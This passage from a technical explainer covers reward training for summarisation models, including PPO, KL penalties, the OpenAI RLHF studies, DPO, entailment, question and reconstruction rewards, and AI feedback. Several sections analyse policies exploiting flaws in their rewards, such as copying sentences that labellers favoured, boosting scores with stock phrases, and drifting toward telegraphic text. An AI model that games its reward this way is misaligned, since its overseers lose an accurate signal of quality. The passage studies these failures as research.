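Here $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, solve the formula for $r$ and put the result into the average full reward, which becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*)$$

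Only the last term depends on the policy, and it is smallest, at zero, when $p_\theta$ equals $p^*$.

How closely this policy follows the reward depends on $\beta$. If a summary has a starting probability of 1% and every alternative has a reward 0.2 lower, a $\beta$ of 0.05 multiplies the summary's odds by $e^{4}$, or about 55, and raises its probability to 36%. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the factor is only 1.5, and the probability rises to 1.5%.

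Nobody can compute $p^*$ directly for real summaries, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. PPO approaches it by sampling.

### PPO's clipped update

REINFORCE uses each sample for one update and gives every word the same multiplier. PPO reuses its samples and estimates how much each word contributed. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The policy writes summaries for a batch of documents. The reward model scores each finished summary, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty.
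2. A second network, the value function, predicts the final reward from the document and the unfinished summary. If a word leads to a better result than this network predicted, it gets a positive advantage $A_t$, and otherwise a negative one.
3. The algorithm raises the probability of words with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. It keeps track of the ratio $\rho_t$ between a word's new probability and its probability when the policy wrote the summary.
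4. Once a word's ratio has moved by more than $\epsilon$ in the direction its advantage favours, the word stops contributing to the update.
5. After a few passes over the batch (four in both OpenAI studies), the policy writes new summaries.

Step 4 comes from PPO's clipped objective, which GRPO adopted, but here each word has its own ratio and advantage. PPO maximises the smaller of two products: the advantage times the ratio, and the advantage times the clipped ratio.

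Suppose a word had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2:

| Advantage | Probability now | Ratio | Without clipping | With clipping | Minimum | Effect on the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Pushed up |
| +0.5 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | None |
| −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.40 | −0.40 | None |
| −0.5 | 0.15 | 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.60 | −0.75 | Pushed down |

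The last row shows why PPO takes the minimum. Because all words share the same parameters, an update meant for other words can accidentally make a bad word more probable. Clipping alone would leave that mistake in place, but taking the minimum lets the algorithm correct it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, describes the result as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective. According to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), clipping approximates a strict limit on the size of each update without the heavy computation of earlier methods.

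Clipping restrains how much the policy changes in each round, but small changes add up over many rounds. Stiennon and colleagues' smaller policy, for example, generated a million summaries in batches of 512, which makes nearly 2,000 rounds. The KL penalty is therefore also useful, because it restrains the policy's total distance from the starting model.

They also gave the value function its own network, which started as a copy of the reward model. An earlier design, in which the value function and the policy shared parameters, earned lower rewards. GRPO doesn't use a separate value network.

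### Sixty thousand choices and a policy that copies

Ziegler and colleagues' main policies started from GPT-2 without any training on reference summaries. People kept choosing between new summaries while the policy trained, and the reward model learned afresh from all the choices 19 times along the way. For the final test, three people compared two systems' summaries of each of 1,024 documents, and the majority decided. The policy trained on 60,000 choices won this often:

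| Opponent | TL;DR | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised model with reward training added | 80% | 74% |
| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% |

Ziegler and colleagues' policy beat human writers 96% of the time but lost to the first three sentences of a post, so it had probably not mastered summarisation. They found that it copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/DailyMail, although nothing in its design favoured copying. For a story about a solar-powered plane stuck in China, the reference summary mentions the attempt to fly round the world without fuel and the aim of promoting renewable energy. The policy copied the article's sentence about the weather grounding the plane, then another about an overnight stop that had stretched into two and a half weeks.

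The policy copied selectively. On TL;DR, its summaries began with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with "hi", "okay" or something similar. GPT-2 without reward training also skipped such openings, so the policy may have learned little from the reward model beyond copying.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Their instructions told labellers to penalise statements that were not in the document but did not mention copying. The authors checked 30 summaries per dataset themselves:

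| Training | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2) | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then reward | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Reward only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The version that began with supervised training copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on TL;DR and 30% on CNN/DailyMail. It also had the highest ROUGE scores of the trained models. But it often mixed up names or combined sentences into false statements, so labellers had good reason to prefer the model that copied.

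Accuracy does not explain why they also preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. The other explanation is that some labellers mainly checked for copying, a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. In that case, the reward model learned their shortcut. Agreement rates support this explanation. When choosing the best of four TL;DR summaries, where chance agreement is 25%, two authors agreed 61% of the time. For an author and a labeller, the paper's text gives 46%, but a table gives 38% and lists 46% as the rate between two labellers. On either figure, the labellers were applying a different standard from the authors.

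Stiennon and colleagues' labellers, who had much more training, later also preferred lead-3 to the CNN/DailyMail highlights, so the preference seems to be genuine on news. On TL;DR, however, they rated simple copying poorly, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' labellers had preferred lead-3 to the references 97% of the time. Better references may partly explain the change, since Stiennon and colleagues had removed the shortest ones, but a reversal this large suggests that many of the earlier labellers were taking a shortcut.

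Ziegler and colleagues noted that it is risky for the same labellers to supply the training data and judge the result. A win then shows that the policy has learned what these labellers choose, including their bad habits. They blamed the problem partly on collecting labels continuously, because by the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices.

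### Better labels

Stiennon and colleagues replaced continuous collection of human comparisons with large batches. After gathering each batch, they trained a new reward model on all the data so far, trained a policy with it, and sampled from that policy for the next batch. The final dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

OpenAI also put much more work into its labellers. It hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so that nobody gained by rushing. New labellers practised on comparisons that the researchers had already made, some with an explanation of the researchers' choice. They then received regular feedback and could ask questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI dropped the worst performers.

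Before reading the post, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This revealed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The labeller then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. The instructions put the most weight on whether a summary conveys the essence of the post, followed by clarity and accuracy.

Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a set of comparisons both had judged, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Guessing between two options would give 50% agreement. Across the whole training set, labellers and researchers agreed about 73% of the time. These rates can't be compared directly with those for four options, but labellers now agreed with researchers as often as researchers agreed with each other.

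The remaining disagreement is partly due to hard choices. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 worries about crying in front of her future mother-in-law while trying on wedding dresses. One summary says, not quite accurately, that she is having doubts about trying on dresses, but it also mentions her trouble with the bridal party. The other accurately says that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law, but omits most of the post. Four labellers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. Some disagreement is not a matter of taste, since researchers who discussed their comparisons with each other agreed about 95% of the time.

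### Summaries that labellers preferred to the references

The policies were larger than GPT-2 and started from models that had already learned to imitate TL;DR references. In the final evaluation, labellers compared each system's summaries with the references:

| System | Preferred to the reference |
|---|---|
| Supervised model, ten times the size of the 1.3B policy | 43% |
| Human feedback, 1.3B parameters | 61% |
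| Human feedback, 6.7B parameters | 70% |
| Human feedback, 6.7B parameters, after length control | 65% |

To control for length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labellers' choices from the two systems being compared and the ratio of their summaries' lengths. They then used the regression to estimate preferences between summaries of equal length. Length explained about a third of the larger policy's advantage over a supervised model of the same size.

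Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the top overall mark to 45% of the larger policy's summaries, 23% of the references and 20% of the supervised model's summaries. The larger policy improved most on coverage of the important points.

This time copying does not explain the preference. About 46% of the word pairs in the larger policy's summaries appeared in the post in the same order, compared with 49% for the supervised model. The policy's ROUGE score was also slightly lower.

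The same group of people still supplied the training data and judged the results, an arrangement Ziegler and colleagues had warned about. But on these final comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other, so they were probably not relying on a shortcut that the researchers would reject. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that a higher learned reward can mean a better summary. However, the reference summaries were written by Reddit users for fellow readers, and OpenAI says that they are not of the highest possible quality, so beating them does not establish that the policy writes as well as a careful person.

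### From Reddit to news

Stiennon and colleagues also had the TL;DR policies summarise CNN/DailyMail articles without further training. Labellers rated the results from 1 to 7:

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on TL;DR, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 |
| Human feedback on TL;DR, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on CNN/DailyMail, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
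| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 |

Training on human feedback about summaries of Reddit posts also improved summaries of news. The resulting policy came close in quality to a model trained on the news highlights, though its summaries were little more than half as long. Ratings of the policy's summaries rose by 0.87 points for each additional 100 characters, and OpenAI concludes that the policy would score higher than the highlights after a correction for length.

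That conclusion requires a long extrapolation. The lengths of the policy's summaries have a standard deviation of only 30 characters, so the average highlight, at 314 characters, is more than four standard deviations longer than the policy's average summary. Nobody knows whether the policy's summaries would keep improving at the same rate if they grew to that length. The uncorrected ratings support the more modest claim that the preferences learned on Reddit also apply to news.

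### Testing the reward model

The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, almost as often as two labellers agreed with each other, although all of its training comparisons came from Reddit.

Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on small changes in meaning by asking labellers to improve existing summaries with minimal edits. The larger reward model preferred the edited version about 83% of the time, nearly as often as other labellers did (about 85%). In a summary about an unreturned crush, changing "I don't like her" to "I still like her" raised the reward by 0.64, which corresponds to a predicted 65% chance that the corrected version would be preferred.

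Another test used summaries in which people's roles had been swapped. The larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model did so 93% of the time.

The reward models were fairly reliable on the kinds of summaries that people had compared, but less so on unusual text. The larger model preferred a post's title to the same title written twice only 58% of the time. The smaller one usually scored a reference summary higher with "What should I do?" added at the end, even on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. Most of the training posts were about relationships, where that question is common, so the model had probably learned to associate it with good summaries.

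The researchers trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised agreement with labellers by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000, which is three doublings, therefore raises agreement by only a little over three points.

These gains required thousands of hours of labellers' time for the comparisons and about 320 GPU-days to train the larger policy. Because of the cost, Stiennon and colleagues did not test the alternative of having labellers spend the same hours writing good summaries for ordinary supervised training.

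### Books too long for the raters to read

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, carried out a version of that test as part of a larger project. Their novels averaged more than 100,000 words, and having people read a whole book before judging its summary would have cost over 50 times as much per judgement. So they divided the work:

1. A program splits the book into short sections, and the policy summarises each one.
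2. The program joins neighbouring summaries, and the policy summarises the result.
3. This continues until one summary covers the whole book.

The same policy, a version of GPT-3 with up to 175 billion parameters, does every step. It also receives earlier summaries from the same level as context. Labellers see only the text summarised at that step, which may be a passage from the book or a set of summaries. To discourage padding, labellers are told to judge how good a summary is for its length.

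Wu and colleagues compared training on human feedback with supervised training, using a smaller policy and only the opening sections of books. A policy trained on 5,000 human-written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 human-written summaries. A policy trained on 10,000 of each did clearly better than one trained on 20,000 summaries. A comparison took a third as long as writing a summary, so the advantage per hour was larger still. Collecting comparisons is therefore a better use of labellers' time than collecting more summaries once the policy writes reasonably well, at least for these short passages. The gains that Stiennon and colleagues reported did not come merely from spending more on labels.

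To test summaries of complete books, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020, after GPT-3's training data ended. Two labellers read each book, each wrote a summary, and they rated each other's summaries and the policy's. Over 5% of the best policy's summaries received 6 out of 7 and over 15% received 5, scores that some human summaries also received. On average, though, the policy's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like a list of events.

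Dividing the task also limits what the policy can learn from human judgements. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the policy wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller who sees only the passage can't correct this error, which passes into every summary built from it. The first step may also drop details whose importance becomes clear only at the end of a mystery novel. A policy can therefore earn high rewards at each step and still produce a poor summary of the whole book. Training on the complete set of steps did no better than training on the first dozen or so sections of each book and their joint summary. Wu and colleagues also found that their last policy trained on the complete set was worse than the one before it.

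### Direct preference optimisation

PPO needs a policy, a reward model, a value function and a copy of the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train only the policy, with the starting model for comparison. Their method, DPO, solves the formula for the best policy for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

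The preference loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same document. $Z(x)$ is the same for both summaries, so it cancels, and with it goes the sum that nobody could compute. Replacing $p^*$ with the policy in training gives a loss on the policy itself, where $y^+$ is the summary that people preferred and $y^-$ is the other:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

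At the start of training, both log ratios are 0, so the predicted chance that people prefer $y^+$ is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training brings the log ratios to +2 and −1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the scaled difference is 0.3, the predicted chance is 57% and the loss is 0.55. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order have more influence on each update. Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy could degenerate without this weighting.

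The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so −1 and −4 give the same loss as +2 and −1. The preferred summary can therefore become less probable, as long as the other's probability falls by a larger factor, and the lost probability then goes to summaries that no one has compared.

DPO removes the separate reward model, and the log ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, acts as the reward instead. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the starting model in the formula builds in the KL penalty. However, DPO gives up sampling from the policy during training. Like REFRESH with its prepared list of extracts, it learns from a fixed set of examples, which makes training simple but means that nothing scores the policy's new summaries.

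Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on TL;DR by training GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the references 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. When the same models summarised CNN/DailyMail articles without further training, the figures fell to 36% and 26%.

They also asked people to compare summaries from several systems with those from PPO at its best setting, and gave GPT-4 the same pairs with two prompts. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 judged which summary covered the important points better. With the other, it also judged which was more concise.

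| System compared with PPO | Preferred by people | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| Supervised model | 43% | 27% | 32% |

People preferred DPO to PPO, but GPT-4 with the simple prompt chose PPO slightly more often than DPO. Rafailov and colleagues found that this prompt led GPT-4 to favour longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so they used the concise prompt for their main results. On individual pairs from the DPO comparison, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time, and people agreed with each other 65% of the time. As with ROUGE, this level of agreement on individual pairs does not guarantee the right result for a whole system, because GPT-4's errors can consistently favour one system.

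### What a win on TL;DR means now

Researchers now use TL;DR and its comparisons largely as a test for training methods. An example from December 2025 is Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*. Their method looks for the training comparisons that led a policy to write bad summaries, reduces their influence on the reward model, and then trains the policy further. They applied it to two language models, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters and Llama 2 with 7 billion. The table shows how often each trained policy beat the supervised model it started from:

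| Training | Judge | Pythia | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward model | 65.8% | 63.6% |
| PPO | GPT-4 | 70.4% | 68.4% |
| PPO and the new method | Reward model | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| PPO and the new method | GPT-4 | 79.2% | 72.5% |

No people compared these summaries. They only helped to set the score below which a summary counted as bad.

The public reward model used as the judge was trained partly on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons, which also supplied the training data for the policies' own reward model. If those labellers had a bias, both reward models could have learned it, and a policy that exploited it would win. The problem is worse for the new method, because Liu and colleagues used the judging model to find the bad summaries that the method was supposed to correct. The method's 11-point gain on that model therefore partly measures its success at raising the score it targeted.

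GPT-4 is more independent, since it had no part in training the policies. Liu and colleagues cite Rafailov and colleagues as evidence that its judgements agree with people's. But in nearly the same comparison in the cited study, PPO against a supervised model on TL;DR, GPT-4 preferred PPO 68% or 73% of the time, depending on the prompt, while people preferred it 57% of the time. If GPT-4 overestimated PPO's win rate by as much in 2025, PPO's win rates of about 70% would correspond to a human preference of less than 60%.

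The models, settings and prompts differ between the two studies, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the effect. The direction is better supported, because Stiennon and colleagues' labellers, Rafailov and colleagues' volunteers and GPT-4 all preferred policies trained on human comparisons to supervised ones. There is no such human evidence for the extra gain from the new method. As judged by GPT-4, that gain is about nine points for Pythia and four for Llama 2, but the earlier study shows that changing the prompt alone can shift GPT-4's results by seven points.

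## Rewards from checks against the source and from model judges

Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model on almost 65,000 human comparisons. Other researchers avoid collecting new labels by computing the reward automatically. Some use a program that checks the summary against its document, and others ask a language model to judge the summary as a person would.

### Entailment by the reference

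One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "Police arrested two men" entails "police made arrests" but not "police arrested three men". Entailment classifiers learn this relation from large public collections of human-labelled sentence pairs. They take a premise and a hypothesis and return the probability that the first entails the second.

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, turned this probability into a reward. With $y^*$ for the reference and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for the sentences of the generated summary, it is

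$$R_{\text{ent}} = \frac{\text{tokens in summary}}{\text{tokens in reference}} \times \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(y^* \text{ entails } s_i)$$

The premise here is the reference. The full article worked less well, probably because the classifier had learned from short texts. Pasunuru and Bansal reason that the article entails the reference, so it must also entail anything the reference entails. But on CNN/DailyMail the article often doesn't entail the reference, as Stiennon and colleagues found when they examined poorly rated highlights. The reward also gives low scores to both invented sentences and true ones about something the reference leaves out, so it measures agreement with the reference more than truth.

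The formula includes the length ratio because very short sentences get misleadingly high entailment scores. But it sets no upper limit, so a summary twice as long as the reference scores 1.2 even if its sentences have an average entailment probability of only 0.6, while a summary as long as the reference can score at most 1.

Another reward changes ROUGE-L so that important words count for more. Pasunuru and Bansal identified these words with a network trained on SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with questions, treating the answers that people had marked as the important parts. When they used two rewards, they alternated between them from batch to batch, which avoids choosing weights for them. All versions used self-critical training and kept some supervised loss.

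| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised) | 39.41 | 36.07 | 18.27 | 27.2% |
| ROUGE-L | 39.99 | 36.66 | 18.93 | 28.2% |
| Entailment | 39.53 | 36.44 | 20.15 | 29.0% |
| ROUGE-L with important words weighted | 40.36 | 37.00 | 19.84 | – |
| Weighted ROUGE-L and entailment | 40.43 | 37.10 | 20.02 | – |

The entailment reward raised the entailment score by less than one point more than the ROUGE reward did. Crowd workers compared summaries of 100 articles from the version in the last row with those from See and colleagues' pointer-generator. They judged the last-row version's summaries more relevant in 55 cases and less relevant in 34, and more readable in 54 and less readable in 33. They did not see summaries from the version trained on ROUGE alone, so the study can't show whether entailment or word weighting contributed anything that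 an ordinary ROUGE reward would not have.

### Entailment by the article

Later classifiers could take a whole article as the premise. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) used one to train policies on XSum, a dataset of about 200,000 BBC articles. Each article's opening sentence serves as the reference, and the rest is the document. Since the opening often contains facts that the rest does not repeat, the document entails only about 20% of the references. Models trained on these references learn to add plausible details. One supervised model wrote that profits had fallen for the second year in a row, although the article reported only a recent decline and a warning the year before.

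Let $E(x,y)$ be the classifier's probability that article $x$ entails summary $y$. The reward for a finished summary is

$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha) \log E(x,y) - \alpha \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the supervised model that training starts from. This is the KL-penalised reward of the previous section, with $\log E$ in place of the learned reward and $\beta = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. The formula for the ideal policy then becomes

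$$p^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; E(x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

Roit and colleagues used $\alpha$ values of 0.1 and 0.2, which give exponents of 9 and 4. If one summary has an entailment probability of 0.9 and another has 0.5, ideal training multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1.8<sup>9</sup>, or about 198, when $\alpha$ is 0.1, and by 1.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 10, when it is 0.2.

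Entailment alone doesn't make a good summary. Suppose an article reports that police in Leeds arrested two men after a robbery and recovered most of the stolen watches. With invented probabilities, three summaries might score as follows:

| Summary | Entailment probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| "There are police in Leeds" | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| "Police arrested two men after a robbery" | 0.98 | −0.02 |
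| "Police arrested two men and recovered all the watches" | 0.05 | −3.00 |

The reward heavily penalises the false summary but scores the useless one slightly higher than the good one. Copying any sentence from the article would also earn nearly the maximum reward. Only the KL penalty favours summaries with useful content, by keeping the policy close to a model that has already learned to write them.

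Roit and colleagues had three raters answer yes-or-no questions about each system's summaries of 100 articles. Raters had to answer "no" if a summary fell short even slightly.

| Training | Entailed, by classifier | Supported, by raters | Salient, by raters | Concise, by raters | Words also in article | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 68.9% | 21.7 |
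| Supervised, entailed references only | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 69.2% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 72.1% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 75.0% | 17.7 |
| Human-written reference | – | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% | – | – |

In this experiment, a higher reward did mean better summaries. The share of summaries that raters considered supported by the source rose from 27% to 57%, with a margin of error of about five points, and the summaries also did better on salience and conciseness. ROUGE-1 fell from 45.3 to 41.8, as one would expect when most references contain unsupported details.

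The summaries became about 18% shorter and used more of the article's own words. Raters did not seem to mind, probably because the policy had learned to leave out invented details. But the three ratings may overlap, since a rater who notices an invented detail might also rate the summary as less salient and less concise.

The classifier was much more lenient than the raters, accepting 95% of the final policy's summaries while they accepted 57%. Training on this reward can do little about errors the classifier misses. The same leniency may explain why supervised training on entailed references barely helped. The classifier kept 60% of the training data, but if raters would accept only about 24% of the references, at least 36 of every 60 references it kept contained something unsupported.

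The entailment reward had less room for improvement on TL;DR, where the classifier already accepted 94.1% of the supervised model's summaries. It raised this share to 99.4%. Stiennon and colleagues' policy, trained on human comparisons, scored 94.6%. That policy started from a different model and wrote longer summaries, so the scores are only loosely comparable, but they give no sign that human comparisons had taught it to avoid unsupported statements.

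### Matching topics

Entailment rewards do not check whether a summary covers the main points. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, designed a reward for coverage. A seven-billion-parameter language model lists five or ten topic phrases for each source document and five for the summary, and another network turns each phrase into a vector. The score is calculated much like BERTScore, with phrases in place of words.

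In early trials, summaries grew to as much as five times the intended length. Li and colleagues therefore added a reward for length. With $L$ for the summary's length and $L^*$ for the target, it is

$$R_{\text{len}} = e^{-|L - L^*|/L^*}$$

A summary of the right length receives a reward of 1, one that is 50% too long receives 0.61, and one that is five times too long receives 0.02. Policies trained with GRPO on the two rewards scored higher than the baselines on ROUGE and in a model's ratings.

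The topic reward doesn't measure whether a statement is true. "Police arrested two men" and "police arrested three men" have practically the same topics. A list of well-chosen phrases could also score as high as a proper summary.

### Questions about the document

A question can test whether a summary contains a particular fact. Arumae and Liu (2019), in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*, made fill-in-the-blank questions from the reference summaries and rewarded extracts from which a reader model could answer them. People could also answer questions well from the resulting extracts, but they did not rate the extracts higher. Scialom and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite!*, removed the need for a reference by blanking out names in the document itself. Such a reward favours summaries that contain many names, whether or not those names are the most important.

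*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) uses questions to train a policy to write summaries that serve as an AI agent's memory. The policy reads a scientific paper in passages of about 500 tokens. After each passage, it rewrites its summary in at most 500 tokens, using only the previous summary and the new passage. At the end, a separate model answers five multiple-choice questions about the paper from the final summary alone. Another language model writes the questions and is told to make them depend on several parts of the paper.

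The answering model can choose one of four answers or state that the summary does not contain enough information. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1/3, and declining to answer 0. Blind guessing therefore earns nothing on average:

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}\right) = 0$$

Jeong and colleagues describe this scoring as their test measure. The task reward during training lies between 0 and 1, so it can't be this score unchanged.

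The option to decline was essential. When the answering model had to pick one of the four answers, it was right 88% to 94% of the time with every method and length limit. It scored 88% even with 100-token summaries from an untrained policy, because a model that knows what the paper is about can use its own knowledge to rule out implausible answers. When it could decline, it scored only 7% with the same summaries. A reward based on forced answers would therefore have given nearly every summary the same high mark.

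A reward after the last passage also provides little guidance on what to keep from the first. Jeong and colleagues added two rewards at every step, both computed by a separate model, $q$, that they had trained in advance. Let $z$ be the new summary, $Y$ the target answers, and $h$ the previous summary and new passage. Leaving out the averaging over tokens, the rewards are

$$r_{\text{answers}} = \log \frac{q(Y \mid z)}{q(Y \mid \text{no summary})}, \qquad r_{\text{grounding}} = \log \frac{q(z \mid h)}{q(z \mid \text{nothing})}$$

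If the summary raises the probability of the target answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the answer reward is log 4, or 1.39. A policy could get this reward by inventing plausible statements that point to the right answer. The grounding reward is meant to prevent this, because an invented claim is no more probable given the passage than without it. But clipped, telegraphic text gets a large grounding reward, because it is improbable without context and so makes the denominator small. Jeong and colleagues use this effect to explain why policies trained on the step rewards alone drift towards such text.

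On 338 papers, the versions compared as follows:

| Training | Score on questions | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None (instructions only) | 31.3% | 68.1% |
| Final reward only | 54.4% | 43.7% |
| Final and answer rewards | 51.5% | 46.9% |
| Answer and grounding rewards | 50.3% | 47.8% |
| All three | 66.4% | 32.0% |

The answer reward helped only when combined with the grounding reward. The full version also phased out both step rewards midway through training. Keeping them until the end reduced the score to 57.1%.

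In another experiment, the policy kept a running description of a simulated chat user, and its final reward depended on a model judge's rating of the description's accuracy at the end of the conversation. A version trained only on the final reward scored 8.79 out of 10 on this measure, MemAgent (an earlier method) scored 8.98 and MaxIM 9.00. When an assistant used the descriptions while chatting, those from the first two methods lowered GPT-4.1's rating of user satisfaction by about 0.3 points compared with having no description, while MaxIM's raised it by 0.05. Jeong and colleagues attribute the difference to errors earlier in the conversation, which a reward for the final description does not penalise. The study had no human users or raters, but it shows that policies with nearly equal rewards can differ clearly in usefulness.

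### Rebuilding hidden text

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, also summarise for AI agents, but their reward needs no questions. The documents are long records of an agent's work, such as web searches, code changes and test results. The reward is computed in four steps:

1. A two-billion-parameter policy summarises the record.
2. A program divides the original record into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random.
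3. A larger model, which does not change during training, tries to write out the hidden blocks from the summary and the visible text.
4. A model judge compares each rebuilt block with the original. Recall $r_i$ is the share of the original content that was recovered, and precision $p_i$ is the share of the rebuilt content that is correct.

With $M$ hidden blocks, a summary of length $|S|$ and a maximum length of $L_{\max}$, the reward is

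$$R(S) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} (r_i + p_i) - 0.1\, \frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

If the model recovers 60% of the hidden content (recall) and 70% of what it writes is correct (precision), a summary of half the maximum length earns 1.30 − 0.05, or 1.25. Using the full length subtracts another 0.05, so it raises the reward only if precision and recall together rise by more than five percentage points. The length penalty is small, but GRPO compares summaries of the same record, so when several let the model recover about the same amount, the penalty determines which scores higher.

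Hiding half the text worked better than hiding a quarter or three quarters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hiding only a quarter leaves too much information in the visible text, so the summary matters less, while hiding three quarters makes the task too hard to provide a clear signal.

They also trained the same policy with a model judge's direct rating of the summary as the reward, with the same data and length charge. The table compares both versions with the untrained model and with an agent that keeps its full record:

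| What the agent reads | Web search (F1) | Coding tasks solved | Questions about past chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.52 | 63% | 0.77 |
| Summary by the untrained model | 0.29 | 51% | 0.43 |
| Summary, trained on a judge's rating | 0.41 | 54% | 0.36 |
| Summary, trained on reconstruction | 0.48 | 59% | 0.47 |

The reconstruction reward gave better overall results on all three tests, while training on the judge's rating made the policy worse than the untrained model at preserving past chats. Both rewards depend on a language model's judgement, but comparing a rebuilt block with its original is a narrower task than deciding how good a summary is. However, on questions about facts that had changed during the chats, the policy trained on the judge's rating scored 0.71, compared with 0.43 for the policy trained on the reconstruction reward.

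Recovering as much as possible is a reasonable aim for an agent that may later need any detail, but less so for a human reader, because the reward is the same for recovering a trivial block as for an important one. Applied to news, it would favour packing in facts over selecting the important ones. Zhang and colleagues collected no human ratings, so it is not known whether people would find these summaries readable.

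### AI feedback in place of human comparisons

The most direct way to replace human labellers is to have a language model compare the summaries. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) did this in *RLAIF*, training a reward model on a language model's choices between pairs of TL;DR summaries and otherwise following much the same procedure as Stiennon and colleagues. Human raters preferred the resulting policy to a supervised one about 70% of the time, and preferred a policy trained on human comparisons to the supervised one roughly as often. When raters compared the two reward-trained policies directly, they preferred each equally often.

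This is good evidence that model judges can supply useful rewards for short summaries of Reddit posts. A judge can also be told what a particular reader wants, which would be expensive to collect from human labellers. *SumForU* (Feng and Jiang, 2025) summarises up to 50 Amazon reviews of a product for a customer whose preferences are described in a short persona. The policy, with four billion parameters, first learned to imitate summaries by the much larger Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B then compared several of the policy's summaries with each other, and PPO trained the policy on the resulting scores.

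Feng and Jiang had the same larger model evaluate the results, along with a model from another company, gpt-oss-120b. Both gave scores between 0 and 1, based on comparisons between pairs of summaries:

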